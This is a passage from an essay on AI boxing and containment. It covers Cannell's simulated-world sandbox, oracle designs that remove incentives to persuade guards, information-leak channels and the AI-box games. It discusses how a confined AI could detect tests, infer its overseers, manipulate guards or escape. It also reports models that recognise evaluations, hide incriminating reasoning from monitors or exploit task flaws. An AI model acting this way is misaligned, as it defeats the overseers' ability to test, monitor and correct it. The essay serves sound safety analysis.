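Cannell made several exceptions to the rule of no contact. The default version of his proposal is an "atheist world", in which the operators never reveal themselves but may still interfere in ways the AIs can barely detect. They could rearrange small details, send dreams or take control of minor characters. Each of these adds new information to the world after it has been built. A single dream would reveal very little, but a careful mind might notice if many researchers had dreams that pushed them towards the same subject.

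He also considered openly theistic worlds, in which the operators would play a god called Omega who performs miracles, issues commands in a world-shaking voice and promises heaven or hell. Omega could tell the AIs to concentrate on their work and steer them away from dangerous truths.

This brings back the self-revelation that Cannell had removed from the story, because the inhabitants would know that someone was out there. The operators could hear the AIs' thoughts, so every prayer would also be a message to the operators and give the AIs a way to answer. The AIs would be wrong about who was listening, but one that recorded which prayers Omega granted would be studying how its guards respond.

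Cannell didn't expect to keep up the pretence forever. One option was to maintain it until people could copy their own minds into computers and think as fast as the AIs. Another was to start "promoting" the best and most ethical AIs, and eventually to tell the rest the truth.

To promote an AI, the operators have to decide whether it is safe, as a gatekeeper does. But they would have much better evidence than a conversation, because they would have a record of how the AI had thought and acted all its life, when it didn't know that anyone outside was judging it. The record would not show how the AI would react to learning that its whole world was a deception, which the operators could find out only by telling it.

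### What an ideal mind could learn from Pac-Man

One of Cannell's critics objected that nobody knows what information a superintelligence would need in order to escape. Cannell answered that intelligence has provable limits, giving the example of AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts its surroundings by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the best expected results. He argued that if AIXI lived in the arcade game Pac-Man, it could never work out that humans exist, and he was as sure of this as he was that two plus two is four.

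One program AIXI would consider contains just the rules of Pac-Man. Another simulates a whole universe in which apes evolve into humans, who invent computers, write the game and put AIXI inside it. Longer programs start with less weight, so if the second program were 1,000 bits longer than the first, AIXI would initially treat it as about 10³⁰¹ times less likely.

Playing the game would never change those odds, because both programs predict the same maze and ghosts. AIXI therefore starts with the idea of humans but never gets evidence for it.

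The argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the program with the humans is longer. The original arcade machine stored about 24 kilobytes of code and graphics, or nearly 200,000 bits. Compression would shorten this a good deal, but a program would still have to specify the plan of the maze, the shapes of the ghosts and the order of the fruit, which are arbitrary. The known laws of physics fit on a page, and Solomonoff induction ignores how long a program takes to run, so a program that simulated billions of years of some simple physics and then pointed to one arcade machine might be shorter than one that described the game directly. Pointing to the machine would also take many bits, because the program would have to pick out one history among an enormous number. Nobody can calculate which program is shorter, so Cannell's certainty was not justified.

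A commenter came close to making this objection. The commenter wrote that to make AIs believe nobody had designed their world, the builders would have to grow it from a very simple starting point, since anything more complicated "screams 'designer of a certain level'". The commenter doubted that any computer could run such a world from its beginning to the rise of a civilisation. Cannell replied that the builders could start only a few generations back. But then the builders would have to invent the earlier history, and the inhabitants might find signs that it was invented.

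The Pac-Man argument is stronger if it relies on limits on computing power rather than on information. No real mind could simulate whole universes to see which of them contain arcade machines. Cannell later moved towards this position. In a footnote to *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), his revision of the proposal, he concedes that a superintelligence with vast computing power might infer the rough shape of the outside world from one short lifetime of observations. He estimated that this would take about as much computing power as all of human civilisation, an amount the operators would almost certainly notice.

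The footnote also mentions a "superintelligent" player of Atari games, which could know humanity only through vague simulations of many universes, most of them full of aliens. It might strongly suspect that somebody had built its world, but it wouldn't know which of countless possible creatures it had to persuade, and words that work on one kind would probably mean nothing to another.

### Flaws in a larger world

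Pac-Man is far too small a world for the society of AIs that Cannell wanted to raise, and much more can go wrong in a larger one. One commenter on the 2010 proposal pointed out that video games look realistic partly because players can't build a microscope, a telescope or a particle collider in them. AIs that thought much faster than their operators would build such instruments, discover that their world was fake and start feeding the operators false information.

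Cannell answered that the simulation has to satisfy only the inhabitants' senses. An eye takes in the same limited amount of detail through a microscope as from a hilltop, so the computer needs to draw only what somebody is looking at. For the night sky, it could use the best astronomical data from Earth. He also argued that dreams prove a convincing world needs no more computing power than the mind that experiences it. Dreams are weak evidence, because dreamers rarely check anything. Cannell acknowledged that dreams aren't internally consistent, but he thought a simulation could do better.

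The philosopher Nick Bostrom has similarly argued that a simulation only has to prevent people from noticing irregularities when they interact with the world in normal human ways. But scientists deliberately interact with it in abnormal ways. Drawing one plausible picture for a microscope is easy, but it is much harder to make that picture agree with every measurement anyone in that world has made, including measurements by people trying to catch each other's mistakes.

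Crude graphics, however, would not give the simulation away. The AIs' senses would develop inside it and adapt to its patterns, so a mind that grew up in a cartoon would find the cartoon real because it would have nothing better to compare it with. The operators would need to worry much more about contradictions than about a lack of detail.

The commenter also thought no human could repair a flaw before much faster minds exploited it. Pausing the world would solve this if the operators noticed in time. They could then rewind to before the discovery and fix the flaw. But suppose an AI comes to suspect the truth in half of all runs, and monitoring catches nine in ten of these cases. Out of every 100 runs, the operators would rewind 45 and keep 55. In five of those 55, an AI would suspect the truth without the operators knowing. Each repair would also put new information into the world, contrary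 to Cannell's rule.

An AI might break out of the simulation without being right about the outside world. The critic who had asked what a superintelligence would need to know recalled that the hero of *The Truman Show* just notices that something is wrong and keeps pushing until the deception collapses. Cannell replied that a simulation would be much better than the show's set, where Truman soon realised that he couldn't travel.

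In a separate discussion on LessWrong, about an AI that lives in a simple cellular automaton, someone suggested that the AI might break out by accident. It would think it had found a strange new law of nature, much as people use quantum mechanics without thinking they are leaving their universe. This is a serious problem for the definition of a Mind Prison, under which an AI needs correct beliefs about the outside to escape. An AI that damaged the computer this way would be dangerous without knowing it, though it would be poorly placed to make plans for the world outside.

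### Useful inventions or ignorant inventors

Cannell hoped the AIs would help develop technologies such as faster computers and the copying of human minds. But their inventions would work on Earth only if their physics closely matched ours, and a civilisation with our physics and good engineers would eventually invent computers and start to think about simulations. It might even build its own simulation and leave the inhabitants to solve the problem, which would bring the operators no closer to an answer.

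He suggested giving different worlds different obstacles. Computers would lag far behind in a world for brain research, while in a world for computer research, brains would seem so powerful that building an AI looked hopeless. He admitted that too many such changes would make the AIs less useful. Another commenter compared the plan to locking a key inside the box it opens, because anyone able to create such a world and its inhabitants would have little left to learn from them.

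### A civilisation in a jar

One reader asked whether Cannell realised that he was proposing "putting an entire civilization into a jar for economic gain because you can". Cannell answered that he hadn't considered the moral implications, and that they were complex. He pointed out that many people hope to move into designed virtual worlds one day. But those people, unlike the inhabitants of his simulation, would choose to go and would know where they were.

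Cannell plans to create minds as much like people as possible, so he can't answer, as Yudkowsky did, that a Friendly AI should not be a person. Some of his safety measures would also harm these minds. When the operators rewind the world by ten years, they erase ten years of everyone's life, along with anyone born in that time.

Cannell took the question more seriously in his 2022 proposal. He suggested that the operators might avoid or fake some of the AIs' pain, and that they should at least store every AI of moral worth so that someone can revive it later. He estimated that a mind would fit in about ten terabytes, which cost roughly $100 a year to store. Storing 1,000 minds would cost $100,000 a year, a small sum for a laboratory that can afford to run them. Cannell still put preventing extinction first. He wrote that it will be a good day when duties to such minds weigh as heavily as the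 danger of extinction, because most of that danger will have passed.

### The 2022 version: magic instead of computers

In 2022 Cannell called his original post "prescient but flawed". His new version no longer aims to produce inventions and uses the simulated world only to test AI designs. He called it a *simbox*, short for simulation sandbox. He also proposed AIs that learn what others want, or what would give those others more control over their future, and then help them get it. He called this plan LOVE, for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment".

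The worlds in a simbox have little technology. Their inhabitants have no computers, or even words for computation or simulation. Magic takes the place of technology, so the operators can still see how an AI behaves when it gains great power. In one test, the AI that wins its world's final struggle must choose between giving up its own life to bring all the others back to life and ruling the world permanently without them. Panels of human judges rate such decisions, and the AI never learns its score.

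Cannell thought knowledge made a mind much more dangerous than talent did. He wrote that an Einstein born in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become another Plato, and more likely a farmer. A powerful AI design raised in such a village would be similarly harmless. AIs that were never taught about computation could still suspect that their world wasn't real. Cannell pointed out that Plato and the Gnostics, an ancient religious movement, wondered whether the world was an illusion long before computers existed, but they had no way to test the idea and nothing to hack.

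He worried more about religion than about escape. An AI that expects a god to judge it may behave well just to reach heaven, and the operators would then learn nothing about whether it cares for others. This reverses his earlier interest in worlds ruled by Omega. He argued that the builders should prefer beliefs without divine judgement, or with judgement on grounds unrelated to kindness. His example was the Aztec afterlife, where a person's fate depended largely on how they had died.

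The no-contact rule has exceptions in this version too. Human players might guide the first AIs, and the operators could copy a whole AI out of the simbox if it were valuable enough. For most AIs, only a score would leave the simbox.

Cannell conceded that a simbox might not hold a moderately superhuman AI that had read much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation. More importantly, the AI's knowledge would spoil the test. He concluded that nobody should try to test such an AI this way.

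People would therefore eventually release a new AI, with the same design as the one they tested but raised in the real world with access to human knowledge. Good behaviour in a simbox is evidence about the new AI only if AIs of that design turn out much the same after very different upbringings.

*Blog post review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, called the approach promising but predicted that it would fail by default, mostly because of the cost of computing. A simulated village might be enough to reveal a psychopath, but showing how an AI treats outsiders would take a larger society. An AI in a world with few resources might also seem less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the world seemed to have plenty, the AI might try to build a planet-sized computer, which the simulation couldn't run. The reviewer guessed that the operators would then end the simulation. The reviewer was fairly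 confident that researchers could prevent escapes if this was their top priority, and moderately worried if they had to trade it off against other goals.

A reader of the review raised the more basic objection that the test is useful only if the AI lives among intelligent, humanlike minds, and nobody has any to put there. Large language models have since weakened this objection, because they can play human characters quite well. But they learned to do so from our texts, so a character might mention a computer, which would undo much of the builders' work.

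Cannell's way of saving money also weakens the evidence. He estimated that 1,000 high-end graphics processors could run between 100 and 1,000 AIs at once, but only if the AIs shared most of their memories and skills. Near copies would tend to make the same choices, so a hundred good results from them would be much weaker evidence than a hundred from AIs that had grown up separately.

### Models that have read about the box

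Companies train today's leading models in the way Cannell warned against. The internet text they use explains computers, simulations and safety tests, and probably includes arguments about boxing AIs. The models can often detect that they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected when researchers were testing it and replied, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

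A model can recognise a test from the opportunity to misbehave alone, even if it finds no flaw in the test. Suppose a model has a million ordinary conversations for every thousand tests, and gets a chance to copy itself to an outside server in ten of the conversations and 500 of the tests. If it knew these figures, it could be 98% sure that any such chance was part of a test. An AI in a simbox couldn't reason like this, because it would never have heard of tests by outsiders.

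OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, acknowledges that awareness of evaluations limits what the company's alignment tests can show. In one test, the model could cheat by exploiting a flaw in the software around the task. Astra never tried to, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to most of the time. But in half of the runs, Astra considered in its written reasoning how someone would grade it. It may have become more honest or better at noticing traps, and the result can't show which.

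Cannell's operators were also supposed to read the AIs' thoughts. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. Transformer, an AI news site, reported that the model could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in an evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

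This means that Cannell's method can't show whether such models are safe. It doesn't refute him, because he had excluded them from his proposal. A laboratory that wanted to use his method would have to train a new model from scratch, without any data from our internet, and give up most of what makes current models useful.

The closest to such a model are small language models trained only on old texts. They are far too weak to show much about how a powerful AI would behave, and even they have sometimes picked up knowledge from later periods.

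## What still gets out when the boxed mind cannot answer

The AIs in Cannell's sandbox have no channel for sending answers, but information still reaches the people who can open the box, because the operators read the AIs' thoughts, score their behaviour and sometimes copy out an invention.

### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed this problem in a talk in October 2009. The singularity in his title is a hypothetical runaway process in which AIs design better AIs, which design better ones still. According to a blog post about the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), Chalmers proposed creating AI in simulated worlds, going slowly, letting nothing in from outside and allowing no "red pills" (which people in the film *The Matrix* take to leave a simulated world). Humans would watch the AIs, but the AIs must not be able to see how the humans react.

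In 2010 Chalmers argued that a perfectly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is no use to people unless it affects them somehow, so they must at least be able to observe it, and observing it gives information to the people who control the exit. An AI that can talk to them can describe the diseases it would cure if they let it out. One that can't talk but has read human texts can work out what behaviour would make observers want to release it.

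The builders therefore have to keep information about themselves out, but they can't do so completely, because any world they design will contain hints about its designers. Chalmers concluded that a mind far beyond the human level would almost certainly escape if it wanted to. He still recommended virtual worlds for early AIs, since people could probably study these AIs for a while without giving them any control over our world.

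Chalmers is right that a world nobody observes is useless, but some information getting out is very different from the AI getting out. He is nearly certain that the strongest minds would escape, and he bases this on how clever they would be, without estimating what they could do with a small leak. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2011) replied with a more modest proposal, a confinement protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefit from it.

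### Diaries and letters

A diary that its writer expected nobody else to read may still move whoever finds it, even though the writer didn't choose the words for their effect on a reader, as people do in letters. In the same way, an operator who reads an AI's private grief might feel as sorry for the AI as a gatekeeper who receives a plea from it.

The difference is how often this would happen. Suppose only one text in a billion would persuade a particular operator to open the box. A mind that isn't trying to persuade anyone will almost never write such a text by accident, but a mind that knows the operator is reading can search for one.

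A mind that cannot reply can still try to influence whoever reads its thoughts, if it suspects that someone does. It could be conspicuously kind in case anyone is judging it, or fill its thoughts with things that most conceivable observers would find valuable. This is much harder than persuading a known gatekeeper, because the mind never learns whether its attempts worked.

The operators can also do the searching themselves without meaning to. Suppose they raise 1,000 AIs, pick the one whose record impresses them most, and base the next 1,000 on it. After three rounds they have selected roughly one in a billion, if each generation varies as much as the last. None of the AIs has tried to impress anyone, but the operators may have ended up with the one best at seeming good to them. They can reduce this risk by testing a few designs and rejecting the bad ones, instead of repeatedly breeding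 from the favourite.

A machine built from a blueprint copied out of the box works the same way whether or not its inventor knew anyone was watching, and it could be dangerous by accident. But an inventor who has never heard of the operators has no reason to hide a trap for them, so ordinary safety testing is more likely to find any fault.

### From silence to free text

*Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, a forum post written partly as a dialogue with an imaginary friend, compares two extreme ways of using a very capable AI. People could give it internet access, or box it, ask it only multiplication questions and let it answer only yes or no. The friend agrees that the second is safer, but objects that a less scrupulous team will sooner or later build an AI too.

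Most proposals for boxing fall between these extremes. One way to compare them is to count the different messages that could come out of each box. If there are *N* possible messages, choosing one conveys at most log₂ *N* bits.

| What comes out | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| A test score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |
| A yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One item from a list of 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
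| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| A 13,000-word conversation | a number about 24,000 digits long | 80,000 |

The last row is very rough. The 13,000 words are the length of Tuxedage's game against Alexei, including the gatekeeper's words. At six characters a word, including the space, that is 78,000 characters. It is also 78,000 bits if each character carries one bit, which is a low estimate for English. An AI limited to twenty yes-or-no answers a day would need about 11 years to convey that many bits.

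The table lists the test score before the yes or no, although the score carries more bits, because an AI in a simbox doesn't know that anyone is scoring it. If it knew it was being scored and understood how, it could choose its score as deliberately as any other message, and the yes or no would be safer.

A short message is safer because it gives the AI fewer messages to choose from. Suppose again that one message in a billion is dangerous, and that people fix the list of permitted messages without knowing which ones are. A list of 2²⁰ messages has about a 0.1% chance of containing a dangerous one. A list of 2⁴⁰ would contain about 1,100, and a superintelligence could presumably find one of them. Nobody knows the real proportion, which surely depends on the question, but the risk grows very quickly with message length.

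The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure its effect. A single "yes" could start a war if the question was whether an enemy had launched its missiles. The count can also miss a channel, such as the timing of the reply. If an AI has ten minutes to answer yes or no and can choose the second in which it replies, it has 1,200 possible messages, or about ten bits instead of one.

### An oracle that gains nothing by persuading

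The usual proposal for getting answers out of a box is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined various ways to control an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. An oracle has no robots or bank accounts, but it can still use its answers to bribe, threaten or flatter the people who read them, or to lead them to do something that eventually frees it.

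In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would get it released, and it values release above everything else. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. They looked for a design in which persuading the guards earns the oracle nothing, rather than trying to make the guards harder to persuade.

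Their *counterfactual oracle* works like this:

1. People ask a question that a machine can check later, such as what a company's share price will be in three months.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a chance device decides whether anyone will see it.
3. Usually people will see it. The oracle first receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do they read the answer.
4. Occasionally the device hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an *erasure*. An automatic judge waits three months, compares the answer with the real price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

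If *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer, one suitable reward after an erasure is −(*F* − *o*)². Suppose *F* is a price that is equally likely to end up at 10 or 20. If the oracle answers 15, its reward is −25 either way. If it answers 10, its reward is either 0 or −100, which averages −50. The oracle maximizes its expected reward by answering with the expected value of *F*, which here is 15.

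Now suppose the oracle writes a brilliant plea for release, which the judge can only score as a forecast of zero. After an erasure, nobody reads the plea and the oracle loses 250 on average. Without an erasure, the plea may well persuade the guards, but the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero. The oracle therefore has no reason to write the plea, however gullible the guards are.

The same design removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with 26 imaginary companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose a company would have made 6. If the oracle announces 6, the company makes 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. An oracle that wanted its published forecasts to come true would announce 10.5, because

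0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network only on the erased cases. It learned to predict the profits in those cases almost perfectly, while its published forecasts stayed wrong. This was intended, because the network was predicting what would happen if nobody saw its forecasts.

Such a forecast is especially useful as a warning, because people who ask about a coming disaster want to know what will happen unless they act, and they hope to prevent it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show that nothing in the world where people read the answer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle gains nothing by changing that world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so people don't have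 to give up any real answers.

### What the design leaves

The argument shows what an AI would do if it cared only about this reward, which training doesn't guarantee. An AI that had picked up some other goal, such as being free, might accept a bad score for a chance to persuade its readers. The design removes an incentive to manipulate people, but the AI keeps whatever ability it has to do so.

Even an AI with the intended goal has no reason to avoid doing harm. If the oracle's answer can include words that don't affect its score, it is indifferent to what those words are. Limiting the answer to a number solves that problem, but an honest forecast that a bank is in trouble could still cause a run on the bank.

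When an answer is erased, people also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first may foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. They need a way to find out the truth without an oracle, such as testing a medical treatment whenever the answer about whether it works is erased. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, learning from a thousand erasures takes about 100,000 questions.

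Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, always lets people read the answer but makes the oracle choose it from a list of answers they believe are safe. For example, it might pick the share that will rise most in the coming week. The oracle gets a reward of 1 for picking the best share, 0 for the worst, and evenly spaced rewards for those in between. The design also allows vaguer questions, such as which research project is most promising. People could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

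Messages that are safe individually may be dangerous in combination. Suppose people trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can check the first half before going on, this is fine. If they can check only the whole answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain from the release. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if it cared about future rewards, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require it to care only about its reward for the current question.

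### An alien AI on the Moon

Astronomers who search for alien civilisations have argued similarly about what to do with a message. In "That Alien Message", people post the aliens' data on the Internet. Real astronomers have adopted principles under which they would also share a signal widely with other scientists.

Hippke and Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* that nobody could make a complex message safe with certainty. Simple pictures are manageable because people could print them and study them on paper. One example is a practice message of 1,902,341 bits, a little under half the size of the story's First Grid. Its length factors into 7 × 359 × 757, which suggests seven black-and-white pictures. But a compressed message or one with long technical diagrams would need a computer, which might have to run instructions that the aliens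 wrote.

Hippke and Learned imagine a message that begins "We are friends. The galactic library is attached" and explains that the library is an AI that will learn our language and answer questions. A government keeps this secret and runs the AI on an isolated computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The researchers talk to the AI, since otherwise there would be no point in running it.

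In Hippke and Learned's scenario, the AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. The offer seems worth accepting, but there is no obvious limit to the trades that could follow. One night the AI tells a guard whose daughter is dying that it can save her in return for something small. It might also say that faults in the box are causing it terrible pain. Staff go home with their own feelings about all this, and someone tells the public. Some people, perhaps eventually a majority, come to see the AI as a saviour, and a democratic government may have to give in. Hippke and Learned conclude that the AI will get out sooner or later.

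This is more believable than a guard who gives in after two hours, because it allows for years of pressure from many people. It resembles the milder argument on the SL4 list, in which satisfied users demand more access to a pleasant AI. But it is still a thought experiment, and it relies on earlier papers about boxing for the claim that a clever enough AI can persuade its keepers.

In their final step, they also conclude too quickly that an AI with some chance of escaping in every period will eventually escape. This is true if the chance stays the same and the experiment never ends. If the chance were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the AI would have less than a 2% chance of ever getting out. The operators could also ask their questions for a year and then end the experiment with the bombs.

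Even so, Hippke and Learned "strongly encourage" people to read a message if one arrives. They think the possible benefit is very large and the risk very small, partly because hostile senders may be rare. So someone who shares their view of boxes can still favour opening a conversation if they have some reason to trust whoever is in the box.

### The case for a few well-chosen bits

Hippke and Learned assume that an AI is useless unless people converse with it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued otherwise in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), which imagines a hostile genie in a bottle that can speak only through a filter. The genie's owner wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the filter let through any valid proof, the genie could choose one with a threat or a trick encoded in it. So the filter checks the proof and tells the owner only whether it is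 valid, always after exactly ten minutes so that the timing reveals nothing.

The owner can still get the whole proof out. They ask one genie for a proof one symbol long, another for a proof two symbols long, and so on until one succeeds. Then they ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0, then for one that begins with 00 or 01, and so on until they have every symbol. A genie that supplies a proof goes free in another world, where it can't affect ours, and one that fails is destroyed. If every genie tries its best to survive, the owner gets the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the genies can find, and no genie can choose which proof that is.

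This takes about two questions for every bit of the proof. Christiano described a faster method that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. Forty questions are enough to find the proof's length by repeated halving, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. The remaining questions add random conditions until only one proof satisfies them all. The filter can then let that proof through.

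Readers objected that the genies might cooperate. One genie could withhold a short, harmless proof and accept destruction so that a later genie could deliver a longer one containing a message. Christiano replied that each genie would care more about its own survival than about anything a later one could achieve. After more thought, he added a note to the post saying that the scheme doesn't work at all. His argument failed because he couldn't show that the genies would have the motives his scheme required, not because of a weakness in the filter. The argument for the counterfactual oracle has the same main gap.

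Some readers doubted that anyone could build a filter that a superintelligence couldn't fool. One thought Gödel's incompleteness theorem ruled it out, but the theorem limits which statements a system can prove, and checking a finished proof is a simple, mechanical task. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes a more careful argument. For any computation, someone could write a program that runs it and then harms people. The program does harm only if the computation finishes. A checker that could recognise every harmful program could therefore determine whether any given computation will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

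The proof is correct, but it only rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every program. A laboratory can use one that rejects anything it can't verify, including many harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions wouldn't work for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, where the AI needs broad knowledge of the world. This is a reasonable point about usefulness, but it implies that people could get safe answers to narrower questions.

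Mathematicians have used a filter much like Christiano's on the very theorem in his example. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, is 17 million lines long. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers converted it into an inert file so that any malicious code couldn't interfere with the checks. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checking programs accepted it. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these programs took less than 28 minutes.

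The verdict was a single bit, but Alpöge had worked with the model directly, so it wasn't in a box. Mathematicians also want to understand the new ideas in the proof, so they have to read parts of it or explanations of it, and those are free text again.

Outside mathematics, people can look for questions with short, testable answers. Suppose a laboratory asks an AI which of 1,000 approved drugs to try against a disease with no treatment. The answer carries about ten bits, doctors already know each drug's side effects, and a trial will show whether it works. An honest AI could save hundreds of trials, while a dishonest one could do little more than waste one. If the laboratory asked for a new molecule instead, it might get a better drug, but it would also have to test something the AI had designed freely.

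Testing can't settle whether the AI is Friendly. The answer is only one bit long, but a wrong "yes" would lead people to open the box themselves.

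## How the story and the games were received and used

Yudkowsky kept the conversations in his AI-box games secret, so people could react only to the results he reported and to Yudkowsky himself. Some thought he had remarkable powers, and others thought he had cheated. On LessWrong, the argument behind the games, that a confined superintelligence could talk its way out, became a stock answer to anyone who proposed keeping an AI in a box.

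### A lesson in doing the impossible

In October 2008 Yudkowsky quoted, with evident pleasure, what members of the humour site Something Awful had written about his first two games. One couldn't see how a gatekeeper could lose, since anyone can type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. Another called him "the scariest person the internet has ever introduced me to." A third thought either the tests were fake or Yudkowsky was an evil genius with mind-control powers.

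On Hacker News, a site popular with programmers and start-up founders, someone noticed that Yudkowsky was a reader and started a topic called "Ask Eliezer Yudkowsky", which users voted onto the front page. He felt obliged to give them something, so he said that he had used no special trick in the AI-box games and suggested that entrepreneurs might learn from that.

In the same 2008 post, Yudkowsky wrote that people usually call a problem impossible because they see no way to solve it, and that it may look less so after a year or five of study. He chose the AI box as his example because it was the easiest of the seemingly impossible things he had done. He argued that someone who merely resolves to make an effort will think for five minutes, reject every idea and give up. The AI player has to remember all the reasons the gatekeeper can refuse, and still intend to get out. He wanted people to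 approach Friendly AI in the same way.

He also used the lesson against boxing, arguing that if Friendly AI looks impossible, people should distrust any solution that takes only ordinary effort, such as keeping an AI in a box. This is a fair criticism of someone who thinks a sealed computer solves the problem. But the lesson is also encouraging for anyone who works hard on boxes, since failing to imagine a safe box doesn't prove that nobody can build one.

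### The standard reply

By then Yudkowsky was already saying that the "standard reply" to boxing was that humans are not secure and a superintelligence will simply persuade them. One LessWrong commenter went further, arguing that if an AI has a 1% chance of talking its way out, no box can be more than 99% secure. Further safeguards wouldn't help, the commenter argued, because the AI could talk its guards into switching them off.

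Carl Shulman, who had released Yudkowsky in the third game, disagreed. He wrote that he was still "an advocate of AI boxing (where it makes sense)", and that other measures can make an AI less likely to try to escape. A prisoner who faces execution after a failed escape probably won't attempt one with a 1% chance of success. The commenter answered that prisoners in North Korean camps do try to escape at about those odds, because staying is so bad. Shulman replied that, with an AI, one tries to make staying fairly good.

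Shulman's arithmetic is right. If other measures deter 19 AIs out of 20 from trying, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes an overall risk of 0.05%. But those measures can deter only an AI that prefers a comfortable box to a slim chance of freedom, so the AI's builders need some influence over what it wants.

A more careful defender of the games wrote that they are meant to show only that a box is not enough on its own, even a perfect one that opens only with the gatekeeper's approval. The games don't test whether a box is useful as one precaution among several, so Shulman could lose his game without changing his view on that.

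### How LessWrong received Cannell's sandbox

In 2010 Jacob Cannell posted *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, which proposed raising AIs in a simulated world without telling them about the one outside. LessWrong's members voted it down so heavily that he said he had lost all his karma. One member explained that the idea was one of the "naive security measures that fail spectacularly against smarter-than-human general AI", and suggested testing any such idea by asking whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant adult, skilled at manipulating people, in the same way.

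Another member liked the sandbox as an extra precaution but would not call it safe, giving the reason "Because humans are not secure." This member more or less assumed that the AI would convince its creators to release it. Cannell called this assumption an unreasonable leap of faith about an AI that doesn't believe it has creators.

Cannell admitted that his idea was similar enough to "That Alien Message" that he should have linked to it. But he insisted that his operators, unlike the outsiders in the story, would not reveal themselves. The remark about insecure humans doesn't address this difference, because it applies only to an AI that knows there is somebody to persuade. The comparison with ten-year-olds is more relevant, because the children are trying to deceive the adult. But they didn't build the world the adult grew up in, and they can't read the adult's thoughts or rewind the day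 if the deception fails.

The discussion improved after Cannell explained this. The member who had brought up the ten-year-olds apologised for taking him for a first-time poster, and objected that only a world grown from a very simple beginning would look undesigned. Cannell asked how the member knew that our own world wasn't a simulation. The member answered that they were confident only that nobody less intelligent had written it. The reply was "Not even agents with really fast computers?", and the member conceded the point, except for worlds where computing takes noticeable resources.

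This concession undermines the comparison with children, because it means that a dull creator with enough computing power might deceive a cleverer mind. Even "That Alien Message", which could be cited against Cannell, contains an example of this. Its dull aliens fool cleverer humans until the aliens themselves end the deception by making the stars flicker.

Other critics did address the difference, asking whether the AIs would find flaws in their world and how anyone could know what a superintelligence would need to learn before it could escape. These are good objections, but they are about keeping the AIs ignorant, so the AI-box games don't support them.

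Some of the hostility had nothing to do with safety. Members told Cannell that the forum was for human rationality, not AI, and that he should have tried the idea in an open thread first. One member thought the community should work out which ways of boxing are better instead of dismissing them all, since people propose boxing so often and "it seems likely that somebody is going to try it."

Cannell's 2022 revision did better, scoring 63 points. Bayesian Investor reviewed *LOVE in a simbox* (2022) and called it very interesting and potentially important, but suspected that many people had given up before reaching the best sections, near the end.

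### The comic and the basilisk

The AI-box experiment reached a much larger audience on 21 November 2014, when the web comic xkcd published a strip called *AI-Box Experiment*. One character warns that a superintelligent AI "can convince anyone of anything", a much stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, which was that such an AI could probably talk its way out. His companion opens the box before the AI has said a word. The AI asks to go back in because it liked the box. When he refuses, it blazes with light and repeats the demand in capitals, and he gives in.

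Readers of *1450*, the comic's page on the fan site Explain xkcd, disagreed about whether this was persuasion or a threat. One pointed out that the cartoonist presumably had no superintelligent argument to write into the strip, and that glowing special effects are a common way to show a miracle.

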